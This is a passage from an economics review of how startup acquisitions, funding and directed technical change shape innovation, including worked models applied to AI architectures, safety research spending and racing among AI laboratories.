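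The acquired firms' average output fell from 1.5 patents to 1.1, while the comparison firms' average rose from 1.4 to 1.9. In the main regression, which also adjusts for calendar year, the estimated fall is 27.2%. Some of the acquired firms had closed, but the estimate was still 23.4% after Alezra and Berquier adjusted for closures. That adjustment is rough because they assumed that an acquired firm with no recorded closing date had closed at the time of the deal unless its patents indicated otherwise. An acquisition raised the probability that a firm would stop patenting by about 10 percentage points, and they attribute most of the overall fall to firms that stopped.

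*Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) also found a decline, with startups filing fewer patents after they were bought. The study was done for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and covers 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. Before the purchase, the startups were highly innovative and their technology was close to their buyers'. The buyers did not increase their own innovation enough to make up for the decline. Berger and colleagues worry that some of these deals serve to limit competition.

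These findings are compatible with the growth that Ederer and colleagues observed, because most of a field's inventors work outside any one startup. Suppose a field produces 100 patents a year, 5 of them from a startup. After a large company buys the startup, the startup files only 3 a year, while everyone else goes from 95 to 110. The startup's output falls by 40%, but the field's grows by 13%. The citation results instead concern the influence of patents that the startup filed before the deal. That influence can grow even if the inventors never file another patent.

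Part of the decline may also come from buyers filing the acquired team's new inventions under their own names. A count based on the startup's name would then fall even if the team worked exactly as before. The result from Berger and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, since the missing patents should have appeared in the buyer's total. But the increase would be hard to detect. If a startup that files 5 patents a year joins a company that files 2,000, moving all 5 to the buyer raises its total by only 0.25%.

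### Leaving research, changing employer and producing less

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) avoids this problem by following people instead of companies. It traces drug-industry inventors through European patents and 513 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. Patent databases often replace the original applicant's name when a patent changes hands, which can make it look as if an inventor had always worked for the buyer. Ornaghi and Cassi restored the original names and reconstructed which company belonged to which group in each year, so they could distinguish inventors who had changed jobs from those whose employer had only changed owners.

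Inventors at acquired firms were between 7.6 and 17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting than similar inventors elsewhere. Those who did patent again were 12 to 19 points more likely to do so for a different company. Ornaghi and Cassi also matched each inventor with others who had the same record before the deal but whose employers had not been acquired. The table shows how many patents each group produced over the next five years.

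| What the inventor did after the acquisition | Patents per inventor | Patents per matched inventor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped patenting | 0 | 3.07 | −3.07 |
| Moved to another company | 1.51 | 3.72 | −2.21 |
| Stayed, without patenting jointly with the buyer's inventors | 1.66 | 3.73 | −2.07 |
| Stayed, and patented jointly with the buyer's inventors | 4.43 | 4.54 | −0.11 |

Among the inventors who stayed, those who worked with their new colleagues were about as productive as their matched counterparts, while those who did not produced less than half of what was expected. This fits the idea that technology goes undeveloped when a buyer fails to connect the acquired team with its own researchers. However, the inventors who collaborated had also been more productive before the deal, so the buyer's staff may simply have sought out the best people.

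The losses measured in the other groups are probably larger than those the acquisitions caused. Movers were compared with inventors who had not changed jobs, so the difference of 2.21 patents includes any loss that would have followed a job change without an acquisition. Similarly, people who stopped patenting were compared only with people who continued, although some would have stopped without a deal. Some of those who stopped may also have stayed in research on work that led to no patent, while others may have retired or taken management posts.

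Acquired firms seem to have lost strong inventors as well as weaker ones. The most productive fifth of inventors were normally 18 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to stop patenting, but this difference disappeared at acquired firms. Ornaghi and Cassi take no position on whether buyers cut projects deliberately or lost people through culture clashes and poor integration.

They do question one figure from the earlier research on drug projects, in which only 22% of the acquired companies' inventors went to the buyer. They call the 78% who went elsewhere improbably high and suspect that it comes from a selected sample of inventors. In their own data, 73% of the target firms' inventors who patented again were still with the same group. The 22% figure is therefore weak support for the claim that drug companies rarely buy firms for their people.

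Departing staff can bring a technique to a new employer, but the results also show that they can produce less for several years because they have lost their colleagues, equipment and projects. AI researchers need less specialised equipment than chemists, which should make moving easier, but someone who leaves a company with a very large computing budget may be unable to continue the same experiments elsewhere.

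### Slack acquisitions

In *Slack Acquisitions*, the law professor Marco Corradi (2026) gives the name "slack acquisition" to a deal in which the buyer gains valuable knowledge but then underuses it, delays it or integrates it badly, without having planned to eliminate a rival. The work may get stuck between departments or lose out to more urgent priorities. His examples range from outright shelving to partial use, and include Microsoft's purchase of the smartphone maker Danger, Apple's of the music service Lala, and Google's of Bump, an app for exchanging data between phones.

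Corradi draws on the OECD study to argue that merger law is wrong to consider only whether a deal was meant to harm competition. He thinks authorities should also ask whether the buyer has a credible plan to integrate, fund and develop what it is buying. Under his proposal, buyers would disclose more about their plans, authorities would consider what happened to innovation after earlier deals, and dominant companies that repeatedly buy startups would face closer scrutiny. A loss of innovation would count as harm even if it was unintended.

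This test is attractive because it does not require proof of motive, which investigators of drug deals found almost impossible to establish from public information. But a plan is easy to write, and an authority has to judge it before anyone knows whether the buyer will follow it. A plan that named a team, a budget and dates would be easier to check later. Most deals would also not face the test under current rules. De Barsy and Gautier cite an estimate that more than 97% of acquisitions in the technology sector were never examined by competition authorities.

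A harder problem is deciding how much use is enough. Many promising ideas fail, and a company that drops a poor one frees its researchers for something better. If authorities penalized companies for every unused technology, buyers might continue weak projects just to appear to be using what they bought. The relevant comparison is with what the startup or another buyer would have done with the technology. The firms that Alezra and Berquier used for comparison went on to file more patents. This suggests that many of the acquired firms would have continued to innovate, but it doesn't show what would have happened to any one of them.

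Neglect and suppression can look the same from the outside, because in both cases the product disappears, the team shrinks and nobody else may use the patents. The motive matters mainly for what happens next. A company that bought a technology to keep it off the market has a reason to refuse licences and enforce non-compete clauses. If the company merely lost interest, it gives up little by licensing the technology or selling it back to its founders, so an authority could more easily agree such a remedy with it. Across many deals, only suppression should be concentrated in technologies that compete with the buyer's products. The decline in core technologies that de Barsy and Gautier found is weak evidence of suppression and does not rule out neglect.

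### What patents miss in software and AI

This evidence covers a minority of startups. Only 17% of the companies that Facebook bought had any patents, compared with 24% for Google and 31% for Microsoft. The chip companies Intel (57%) and Qualcomm (70%) were the only buyers for which most of the acquired startups had any. De Barsy and Gautier write that a startup might not patent its work because it prefers secrecy, finds the process too slow or costly, sees little risk of imitation, or has an invention that does not qualify.

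Those reasons apply strongly to AI. Much of what a buyer wants from an AI startup is code, training data, a trained model, or knowledge of which methods fail, and the startup can keep most of this secret. A buyer could abandon all of it, or use it in every product it sells, without changing the patent record. When AI researchers share their work, they often publish papers or release open software, which a study of patents also leaves out.

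Patent classes are also too broad to show some changes of research direction. A class for neural networks can include both methods for making a network more capable and methods for finding out why it gave a certain answer, so a team could switch from one to the other without changing the number of patents in that class.

Patents also appear late. US law generally requires publication within 18 months of filing, and the patent office takes 32 months on average to grant a patent. De Barsy and Gautier ended their study period five years before they collected their data to avoid missing citations in pending patents. By that standard, researchers will have to wait until around 2030 to judge the AI deals of 2024 and 2025 by patent citations.

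These studies define an acquisition as the purchase of a company, and De Barsy and Gautier explicitly exclude licensing deals. In a license-and-hire deal, the patents can remain with the startup, so an ownership database may show no change even though most of the people who understood the technology have left.

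## How the prospect of a sale changes what startups work on

A founder who hopes to sell a company has a reason to choose research that a likely buyer would pay for. This can change a startup's direction years before a deal, and the change may last even if no buyer makes an offer. A study that compares research before and after acquisitions can miss the effect, because the startup may have adjusted before the period the study covers. Using startups that nobody bought as a comparison group does not solve the problem, since many of them also hoped to sell.

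In 1988, the economist Eric Rasmusen described a simple form of this called "entry for buyout," in which a company enters a market mainly so that an incumbent will buy it. Economists have since modeled which projects such a company chooses.

### Dividing a budget between two projects

Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2024), in *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, consider a startup with a fixed budget and two possible projects. The rival project would produce a better version of an incumbent's product, and the non-rival project would produce something for a market where the incumbent is not active. The startup divides its budget between the projects, learns which succeeded, and then bargains with the incumbent over a sale. Dijk and colleagues think this order fits digital technology, where buyers often know how the research turned out.

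Let x be the share of the budget that goes to the rival project. That project succeeds with probability x/(x + a), and the non-rival one with probability (1 − x)/(1 − x + b), where a and b measure how difficult they are. The startup receives V₁ from the incumbent's market if the rival project succeeds and V₀ if it fails. V₀ is more than zero because the startup can still enter with a product as good as the incumbent's. A successful non-rival project earns N. The startup chooses x to maximise

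x/(x + a) × V₁ + a/(x + a) × V₀ + (1 − x)/(1 − x + b) × N.

At the best x, moving a little more money from one project to the other gains nothing:

a(V₁ − V₀)/(x + a)² = bN/(1 − x + b)².

Only the difference between V₁ and V₀ affects the division, so a sale that raised both by the same amount would leave the research unchanged.

Without a sale, V₁ and V₀ are simply the startup's profits as an independent company. With a sale, they become prices. Let E be the startup's profit in the incumbent's market if it stays independent, I the incumbent's profit in that case, and M the profit of the combined company, which no longer faces competition. If the startup has bargaining power δ, between 0 and 1, the price is

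E + δ(M − E − I).

Suppose the new product is 1.5 times as good as the old one and the two companies split the gain equally (δ = 0.5). With units that give whole-number profits, the model's formulas produce these values:

| | Rival project succeeds | Rival project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Startup's independent profit (E) | 64 | 16 |
| Incumbent's profit (I) | 4 | 16 |
| Combined company's profit (M) | 81 | 36 |
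| Gain from a sale (M − E − I) | 13 | 4 |
| Sale price | 70.5 | 18 |

Suppose both projects are equally difficult (a = b = 1) and N is 48. If the startup cannot sell, success in the rival project adds 64 − 16 = 48, the same as success in the other project, so the startup divides its budget evenly. If it can sell, success in the rival project adds 70.5 − 18 = 52.5. The condition becomes 52.5/(x + 1)² = 48/(2 − x)², which gives x ≈ 0.534, so the startup moves about 3% of its budget to the rival project.

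The prospect of a sale can shift a startup's investment toward the rival project because a sale ends the competition between the new product and the old one. Ending that competition is worth more when the new product is better and the old one was holding down its price. The argument fails if the new product is so good that the old one hardly competes with it. The startup then earns almost as much alone as the combined company would, so a sale adds little. In the model, the prospect of a sale reduces investment in the rival project once the new product is more than 21/11 (about 1.9) times as good as the old one.

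The two effects differ greatly in size. If q is the ratio of the new quality to the old, the formulas imply that a possible sale multiplies the reward for success in the rival project by

1 + δ(21 − 11q)/(16q)

for q up to 2, where the new product drives the old one out of the market. A startup with all the bargaining power would see its reward rise by up to 62% for a product only slightly better than the incumbent's, but fall by at most 3% for a radically better one. The model therefore predicts a strong pull toward near-copies and hardly any push away from breakthroughs.

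The result changes if the market has several incumbents. Buying a startup whose rival project failed is then not worthwhile, because the buyer would still face the other competitors. Founders can sell only if the rival project succeeds, so they always put more into it. They also do so if the two products appeal to different tastes and the buyer would keep selling both.

Dijk and colleagues also examine purchases made before the results are known, so the buyer divides the budget. It invests more in the rival project than the startup would have if the quality gain is small, and less if it is large. In the drug model, the replacement effect always weakened the buyer's incentive, but in this model the startup has one too, because a better product would replace the profit it could earn with an ordinary one.

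### Which mix is better for consumers

Founders compare profits, while consumers care about what they get from each product beyond its price. In the example, a planner who acted for consumers and could make companies sell at cost would value success in the rival project at 90. The prospect of a sale raises that project's share of the budget from 50% to 53%. This would improve the mix if the non-rival product were worth 60 to consumers, because the planner would then put 65% into the rival project. It would make the mix worse if the non-rival product were worth 150, because the planner would then choose 31%.

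More generally, the shift helps when it favours a project that the startup was neglecting because most of its benefits go to consumers. The shift can also go too far, so that a startup that was investing too little in a project ends up investing too much.

Consumers can lose even when acquisitions improve the mix of research, because the buyer then sells without competition. In the first case above, for example, consumers' expected benefit falls from 58 to about 45. Dijk and colleagues show that consumers always lose from allowing acquisitions when the quality ratio is below 21/11. Above that ratio, they can gain only if the non-rival product is valuable enough to them.

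Teh and Wang, in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, use the same expression, M − E − I, to question whether lenient merger rules encourage disruptive research. A more disruptive product lowers the incumbent's profit, which makes a purchase more attractive. But it also raises what the startup could earn alone, which leaves less to gain from a sale. If the second effect is large enough, easier mergers steer founders toward less disruptive work. Easier mergers could likewise steer them toward either a substitute for the incumbent's product or a complement to it. The article came out of a research collaboration with Amazon, which buys many startups, though its conclusion gives little support for letting Amazon buy more.

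### How incumbents and other startups respond

The incumbent in the first model does no research. Dijk and her co-authors drop that assumption in *Start-up acquisitions, strategic R&D, and the entrant's and incumbent's direction of innovation* (2024), where both companies divide their research between a contested market and one where they do not compete. Under some conditions, an incumbent that expects to buy the startup moves research into the contested market, because it will profit from having that market to itself after the purchase. The startup can then expect to earn less there, which gives it a reason to move its own research elsewhere.

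An earlier version (2023) reports that this second effect outweighs the startup's usual incentive to work in the contested market when its bargaining power is below a threshold. That makes sense, because a startup that would get only a small part of the gain from a sale has little reason to stay in that market. An observer would see a small company abandon a promising line of research while a large one expanded its work there, possibly before any deal.

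Startups that are not takeover targets may also change their plans. In *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones* (Teh, Banerjee and Wang, 2026), acquisitions can discourage other startups from entering a field and distort the research of those that do. With fewer challengers, the incumbent may then shelve the technology it bought. Teh and Wang note that a purchase can instead lead other startups to invest more if they expect the buyer to shelve the project, because they will face less competition.

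### Catering to likely buyers

These models leave out how startups pay for their research. Most venture capital funds have to return money to their investors by a fixed date, so a startup they back must eventually sell itself or list on a stock exchange. In *Essays in Entrepreneurial Finance*, Warg (2023) studied a sample of 33,435 venture-backed American startups, of which 26% were acquired and 9% went public. Warg calls it "catering" when a startup adapts its research to a potential buyer's needs.

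In her model, a startup needs at least one more round of investment before it can go public, and a buyer may turn up first. The founders choose how much to cater to a buyer, c, for example by building a feature that is useful only in combination with a product the buyer already sells. Catering raises the price a buyer would pay, though each further unit adds less, and lowers the company's stock market value by κc, where κ is the cost of each unit.

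Catering to buyers is more likely to benefit a startup when investors are hard to find. If buyers arrive at rate μ and investors at rate λ, the chance that a buyer comes first is μ/(μ + λ). Suppose a buyer appears every four years on average. If an investor appears every year on average, the buyer comes first 20% of the time. If investors also appear only every four years, the figure rises to 50%.

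Catering to likely buyers also helps a startup negotiate with investors. If it could sell for more, it has a better alternative to their offer and can give up less of its stock. This advantage matters most when investors are scarce, so competition among venture funds weakens the incentive to cater to buyers.

To test this, Warg measured how many words startups' patents and trademark descriptions shared with those of listed companies, which represented potential buyers. Two texts that each had 100 different words and shared 25 of them would score 25 out of 100. Using trademarks let Warg include more startups, because 55% had at least one trademark while only about a quarter had a patent. For each startup, Warg looked at the ten listed companies whose existing patents or trademarks were most similar to its own.

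Startups moved toward areas where companies had recently bought similar startups. One additional acquisition in the previous three years was associated with similarity scores that were 1% to 1.5% higher for new trademarks and 0.3% higher for new patents. These effects are small, and a growing market could explain them by attracting both researchers and buyers.

Better evidence comes from a change in pension rules. Between 1992 and 2013, American states one after another let their public pension funds invest in riskier assets, including venture capital. Pension funds tend to invest close to home, so startups in these states could raise money more easily. Warg compared them with startups in similar industries in states that did not change their rules around the same time. In the states that changed their rules, startups' new trademarks became about 4% to 5% less similar to those of the listed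 companies, and their new patents a little over 2% less similar.

The trademark result held after Warg controlled for trends that affected all startups close to the same listed company, but the patent result shrank and was no longer statistically significant. There is weak evidence that patenting startups turned away more from areas with many recent acquisitions, as the model predicts. Trademarks showed no such pattern. An earlier version, *The Acquisition Option and Startup Innovations* (2022), found a larger fall for patents (about 4.5%) than for trademarks (about 2%). The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

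A more basic problem is that similar words can describe either a complement or a competitor. A startup that builds an add-on for a company's database and one that builds a rival database could both score as highly similar to that company. Warg's results are good evidence that easier funding makes startups more independent of large companies' existing work, but they cannot show whether the hope of a sale leads founders to assist those companies or to challenge them.

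### More startups, but not clearly more growth

Some research, like some drug projects, might never begin if founders could not hope to sell their companies. *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* (Fons-Rosen, Roldan-Blanco and Schmitz, 2022) weighs the loss of such research against the harm from acquisitions, using a model of the whole economy fitted to American data on patents and startup purchases.

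In Fons-Rosen and colleagues' model, a ban on startup acquisitions affects growth in three ways. It reduces the number of startups by removing one way for founders to make money. It changes the share of startup ideas that are put into practice, because buyers may have lower costs than startups but also have existing profits to protect. Finally, it leads incumbents to invest more in their own research, because with fewer startups trying to displace them, they can expect to profit from an improvement for longer. The researchers found that the gains slightly outweighed the loss of startups, and that a ban would raise annual growth by 0.03 percentage points.

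In a revised version from May 2024, a ban instead lowered growth, from 2% to 1.97% a year, and reduced the rate at which startups form by 16.8%. Fons-Rosen and colleagues had changed both the model and the data. In the new model, incumbents could sell several products and buy startups unrelated to any of them. The estimated effect of an acquisition on citations to the startup's patents, which they use as a sign that someone is putting its ideas into practice, fell from an average increase of about 22% to almost nothing. Because they made these changes together, comparing the two results does not show which change reversed the effect on growth.

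The later result depends heavily on the acquisition premium, the percentage by which the purchase price exceeds the startup's value as an independent company. The main estimate uses a premium of 49%, so a startup worth $10 million on its own would sell for $14.9 million. If the premium were above 90%, which would put the same startup's price above $19 million, a ban would raise growth. At such prices, incumbents gain less from each purchase and lose more when startups threaten them, so a ban does more to encourage incumbents' own research.

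In the newest version of their paper, Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) recommend a high tax on startup acquisitions. The tax would cut the number of acquisitions by more than half and improve welfare by the equivalent of a 0.48% rise in consumption. Banning only killer acquisitions would bring almost no benefit once the rest of the economy adjusted.

In all three versions, restricting acquisitions leads to fewer startups, but the results give little basis for a firm conclusion about growth. The disputed effect is also small, since a difference of 0.03 percentage points a year would change the size of the economy by less than 1% after 30 years.

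These models also cannot show whether acquisitions improve the direction of research. In the 2024 version, a startup's idea applies to a randomly chosen product, so founders cannot cater to a buyer. The models of Dijk and colleagues let the startup choose its projects but assume that it already exists. A full assessment would have to cover both startup formation and project choice, since a ban might leave fewer startups but make the remaining ones more independent.

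### An AI founder's choice

None of these studies tests how AI founders choose projects, so applying them to AI requires inference. Suppose a founder can build either a tool that improves a large developer's models or a new architecture that would replace them. The tool will probably work, but it would earn little without access to the developer's systems. The architecture will probably fail, but if it worked, it would take all of the developer's customers. The figures below are invented, and they assume that a failed project earns nothing and that the two companies split the gain from a sale equally.

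| | Tool | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 4% |
| Startup's independent profit | 5 | 120 |
| Developer's profit if the startup stays independent | 100 | 0 |
| Combined profit after a sale | 115 | 120 |
| Gain from a sale | 10 | 0 |
| Startup's expected payoff without a sale | 4 | 4.8 |
| Startup's expected payoff with a possible sale | 8 | 4.8 |

Without a potential buyer, the founder would choose the architecture. The prospect of a sale doubles the tool's value but adds nothing to the architecture's, so the founder switches to the tool. The developer that might buy the startup doesn't have to suppress the architecture or even know that anyone had considered it.

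The conclusion changes if the new architecture is only somewhat better than the developer's models. The two companies would then compete on price, and both could gain a great deal from a sale, as in the first example. Having several large AI developers in the market could also favour the architecture, given Dijk and colleagues' findings on markets with several incumbents. Founders may even be able to sell after failing, because a license-and-hire deal can pay for a team whose product has few customers, which reduces what founders stand to lose by attempting a risky project.

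Funding also affects what startups work on. A founder developing a new architecture may need a very large training run, and so depends more on investors than a founder building tools does. If Warg's model applies, plentiful venture capital should make such projects easier to pursue and reduce catering to potential buyers. Goodfire's refusal to sell to OpenAI is consistent with this, since Goodfire is well funded, but one company is weak evidence. Venture capital might protect a startup's independence less if it comes from a likely buyer.

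There is little direct evidence on AI. Teh and Wang give the example of chip startups that design processors to fit Nvidia's platforms, but they do not test whether the hope of a sale caused that choice. Warg includes software and semiconductor companies in the sample but does not report results for AI separately.

The effect on safety research depends largely on whether a buyer would pay for the result. A founder who hopes to sell an interpretability tool to a large developer has a reason to make it work on the transformers that the developer already uses. This could direct effort to the models that affect the most people, but it would leave less for studying architectures that no large company sells yet and for tests whose main benefit is to inform the public about a developer's faults.

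## Why research effort moves between directions: models of directed technical change

A founder choosing between building a tool and a new architecture compares what each would earn. Models of directed technical change assume that every researcher in an industry makes the same comparison. When many researchers improve one technology, its price and market change, which changes the reward for improving it further. A merger or partnership can therefore redirect research at companies outside the deal.

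### Two technologies and the profit from improving each

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed the modern theory of directed technical change in articles from 1998 and 2002. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied it to clean and dirty energy, but the reasoning works for any two technologies that buyers can combine or choose between.

In each period, every scientist in the model picks technology 1 or technology 2. Someone who picks technology 1 succeeds with probability η₁, improves one type of machine by a fraction γ, and has a monopoly on the improved machine for one period. If a share s₁ of all scientists choose technology 1, its average quality A₁ grows as follows:

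A₁ (now) = (1 + γη₁s₁) × A₁ (one period earlier).

For example, if research has a 20% chance of success and each success makes a machine 50% better, a technology that attracts every scientist improves by 10% per period on average, and one that attracts none does not improve.

Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. The ratio of the two expected profits, Π₁ and Π₂, is

Π₁/Π₂ = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂).

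Here p is the price of what each technology produces, L is the number of workers using its machines, A is its quality at the start of the period, and α is the share of the product's value that goes to machines instead of workers. The price term, called the price effect, favours the technology whose product is scarce and expensive. The term with L, called the market-size effect, favours the technology with more users. The last term favours the more advanced technology, because a 50% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 50% improvement to a poor one.

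When a technology pulls ahead, its higher productivity raises the return to further research on it, but the lower price of its product reduces that return. In this model the two effects cancel out almost exactly, so the net effect depends on market size. Market size depends on how easily buyers switch between the products, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 4, a 10% fall in one product's relative price raises its relative sales by about 50%. If ε is 0.5, the same fall raises them by only about 5%. Products with an ε above 1 are called substitutes, and those with an ε below 1 are called complements, because buyers want them together.

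When progress within a single period is small, the formula simplifies to

Π₁/Π₂ ≈ (η₁/η₂) × (A₁/A₂)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Suppose α is one third, both technologies are equally easy to improve, and technology 1 is 20% better. If ε is 4, the exponent is 2, and research on technology 1 pays 1.2² = 1.44 times as much as research on technology 2. If ε is 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, and research on technology 1 pays about 6% less. When the technologies are close substitutes, research therefore goes to the better one and widens the gap, which economists call path dependence. When they are complements, research goes to the worse one until it catches up, and scientists then divide their effort between the two.

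### A test on car engines

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested these predictions on 3,412 firms with car-related patents between 1986 and 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they kept only those that a firm had tried to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States.

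Expensive fuel makes clean cars more attractive, so it should redirect research toward them. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and the researchers calculated a fuel price for each firm by weighting each country's price according to how many patents the firm had sought there before 1986. For a firm with 20 early patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would count twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of the two economies. A firm's later research could not affect these weights, and comparing firms within the same year removed the effect of worldwide trends.

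A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The data are consistent with an increase in clean patents of anywhere from about 2% to 17%. Still, the two kinds of research moved in opposite directions, as the model predicts for substitutes.

The firms' past patents mattered too. A firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents went on to file 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. Other firms' patents had a similar influence. When other firms' stock of clean patents grew by 10% in the countries where a firm's inventors worked, the firm filed 2.7% more clean patents. When their stock of dirty patents grew by the same amount, it filed 1.7% fewer clean ones. If AI researchers respond to colleagues in the same way, a buyer that moves an acquired team into a large group of transformer researchers could shift the team's work toward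 transformers without ordering it to change.

The car industry partly escaped path dependence. Firms filed one clean patent for every ten dirty ones in the 1980s, and six for every ten by 2005. Aghion and colleagues also studied "grey" patents, which make combustion engines more efficient. The effect of fuel prices on grey patents fell between the effects on clean and dirty ones, because expensive fuel makes fuel savings more valuable but shrinks the market for combustion engines. Expensive computing power could have a similarly mixed effect in AI, since it rewards both more efficient transformers and designs that might replace them.

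### How a lead grows: transformers and an alternative

Most people who use a chatbot or a coding assistant care little about the architecture behind it. Transformers and an alternative architecture that does the same job are therefore close substitutes, and the model of directed technical change predicts that the early leader will attract the research.

The table below uses invented values: transformers start out 20% better, ε is 4, α is one third, and an attempt to improve either design succeeds 20% of the time and makes that design 50% better. The last column shows how often research on the alternative would have to succeed before scientists switched to it.

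| Periods elapsed | Transformers' lead in quality | Profit from research on the alternative, as a share of the profit from transformers | Success rate needed to attract scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 69% | 29% |
| 5 | 93% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 | 211% | 10% | Impossible (above 100%) |

Scientists in this example neglect the alternative because each improvement to transformers enlarges the market for the next one, not because the alternative gets worse. The alternative may even be more promising. Suppose research on it succeeds half the time, so that it would improve by 25% a period if everyone worked on it. After five periods of neglect, it could still catch up with transformers in three more. But nobody would switch, because a scientist's monopoly lasts only one period and the alternative would not pay within that time.

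In the model, a subsidy for the lagging technology only has to last until that technology catches up, after which scientists prefer it without support. With equal success rates, catching up would take about two periods if the subsidy began immediately and seven if it began after five periods. A patient, wealthy buyer or investor could do the same by funding the alternative through its unprofitable years. However, a buyer that already sells transformers has less incentive to do so because of the replacement effect.

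The example probably exaggerates the lock-in because it assumes that progress on one design does nothing for the other. Researchers can use much of the data, software and hardware developed for transformers on other designs. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results still hold with limited spillovers between technologies, but the leader's advantage shrinks as more knowledge carries over.

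### Why safety research can follow capabilities or fall behind

The same theory makes no single prediction about safety research, because buyers only sometimes reward safety. Suppose a hospital would pay 100 for an AI assistant that rarely makes dangerous errors, and 10 for an equally capable one that often does. Making the unreliable assistant reliable adds 90 to its price, while making it 10% more capable adds perhaps 1. If later progress in capabilities doubles both prices, making the assistant reliable adds 180. Safety and capabilities are complements here, so progress in capabilities draws research toward safety.

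Now suppose the research is unchanged, but the hospital cannot tell the two assistants apart, or someone else bears the cost of the errors. Both assistants sell for 100. Reliability adds nothing to the price, while 10% more capability adds 10. The developer has no commercial reason to work on safety, however far it lags, because the price effect can help a lagging technology only if somebody pays for it.

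Safety tools can also be substitutes for capabilities. A hospital that wants fewer errors could buy software that checks its current model, or wait for a model that makes fewer errors. If better models make the checking software unnecessary, its market shrinks and scientists stop doing research on such tools. That would do little harm if the new models were safe, but they might make fewer visible errors and have new faults that nobody is looking for.

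To help separate these cases, *Safetywashing* (2024) proposes that researchers report how closely the scores on each safety test track general capabilities. Ordinary commercial research will probably improve a score that rises whenever models become more capable, but progress on other scores may depend on separate safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies a related standard to individual methods by considering whether they improve safety relative to capabilities. A method that improves both at the same rate can be useful, but it doesn't change the balance between them.

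Interpretability research that reduces a chatbot's false statements is profitable in much the same way as capabilities research, but looking for hidden faults is profitable only if a customer, a regulator or a court holds the developer responsible for them.

### What a society would choose

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, studies how someone weighing all the benefits and harms would divide research between technologies that raise consumption and those that save or endanger lives. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life gives them more to enjoy. Suppose the well-being from a year of life is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Doubling consumption from 2 to 4 then raises the value of a year of life from 2 units of consumption to 12 (valued at the margin). Because the value of life can grow faster than income, a richer society should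 shift research toward safety.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) uses a model of directed technical change to extend this idea to catastrophes that could end civilisation. In the model, risk first rises as technology becomes more powerful, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster technological development can reduce total risk, because it brings both safety solutions and the wealth to pay for them sooner. The later paper treats technology as a single quantity, so it is more about the rate of research than its direction.

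These models describe what a planner would want, and companies may do something else. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that even if the risk of an AI catastrophe were about 1%, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a lower estimate by Jones that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile. Spending on AI safety research is close to zero as a share of GDP. Greater wealth will not close this gap by itself, because a developer gains from people's desire for safety only if that desire affects its sales, fines or damages.

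### What consolidation changes

Consolidation among AI developers would affect the reward for safety research in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

The number of customers for safety tools can affect whether they get developed. Suppose a startup needs 30 to develop a testing tool, and each of five developers would pay 10 for it. The startup can earn 50, so it goes ahead. If the five merge into two and each still pays 10, the startup can earn only 20 and gives up. But if each developer pays in proportion to its number of users, the startup still earns 50. Two large developers might also bargain harder than five small ones, or build the tool themselves. In-house development could reduce total spending on safety without reducing safety, because one team would replace several that were doing the same work.

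Another factor is the share of accident costs that a developer bears. Suppose a serious accident would cost the AI industry 100 in lost sales, spread across developers by market share, and a safety project costing 30 would prevent it. Five equal developers would each save 20, so none would pay for the project alone. If two of them merged, the new company would save 40 and would pay. This is the main economic argument that larger companies invest more in safety. But it covers only losses that fall on the industry. If the accident also cost the public 1,000 and nobody could make the developers pay, the merged company would ignore that cost, as the smaller ones had.

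Pressure to race can strengthen or overwhelm this effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete to build AI able to surpass human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake, while an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger along the way, by at least

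Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (the loss from waiting), κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The second term is the advantage a laboratory would give up to its rivals by waiting. If all the laboratories followed a common rule, delay would not change who wins, and the threshold would be only r.

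With three laboratories and Gan's illustrative values, the threshold is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. The table shows how the number of laboratories changes the result.

| Laboratories | Threshold for accepting a month's delay | Computing power for capabilities research | Computing power for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 5% |
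| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 5% |

In Gan's model, research is far less tilted toward capabilities when there are fewer laboratories. Gan fixes safety at 5% of computing power, so any computing power no longer used for capabilities research goes to customers. The model therefore supports the claim that consolidation slows capabilities research, but it cannot show whether consolidation increases safety research.

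The numbers are based on a hypothetical scenario. The 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities. The relative importance of the two terms depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if the laboratories already have to count all the danger they add.

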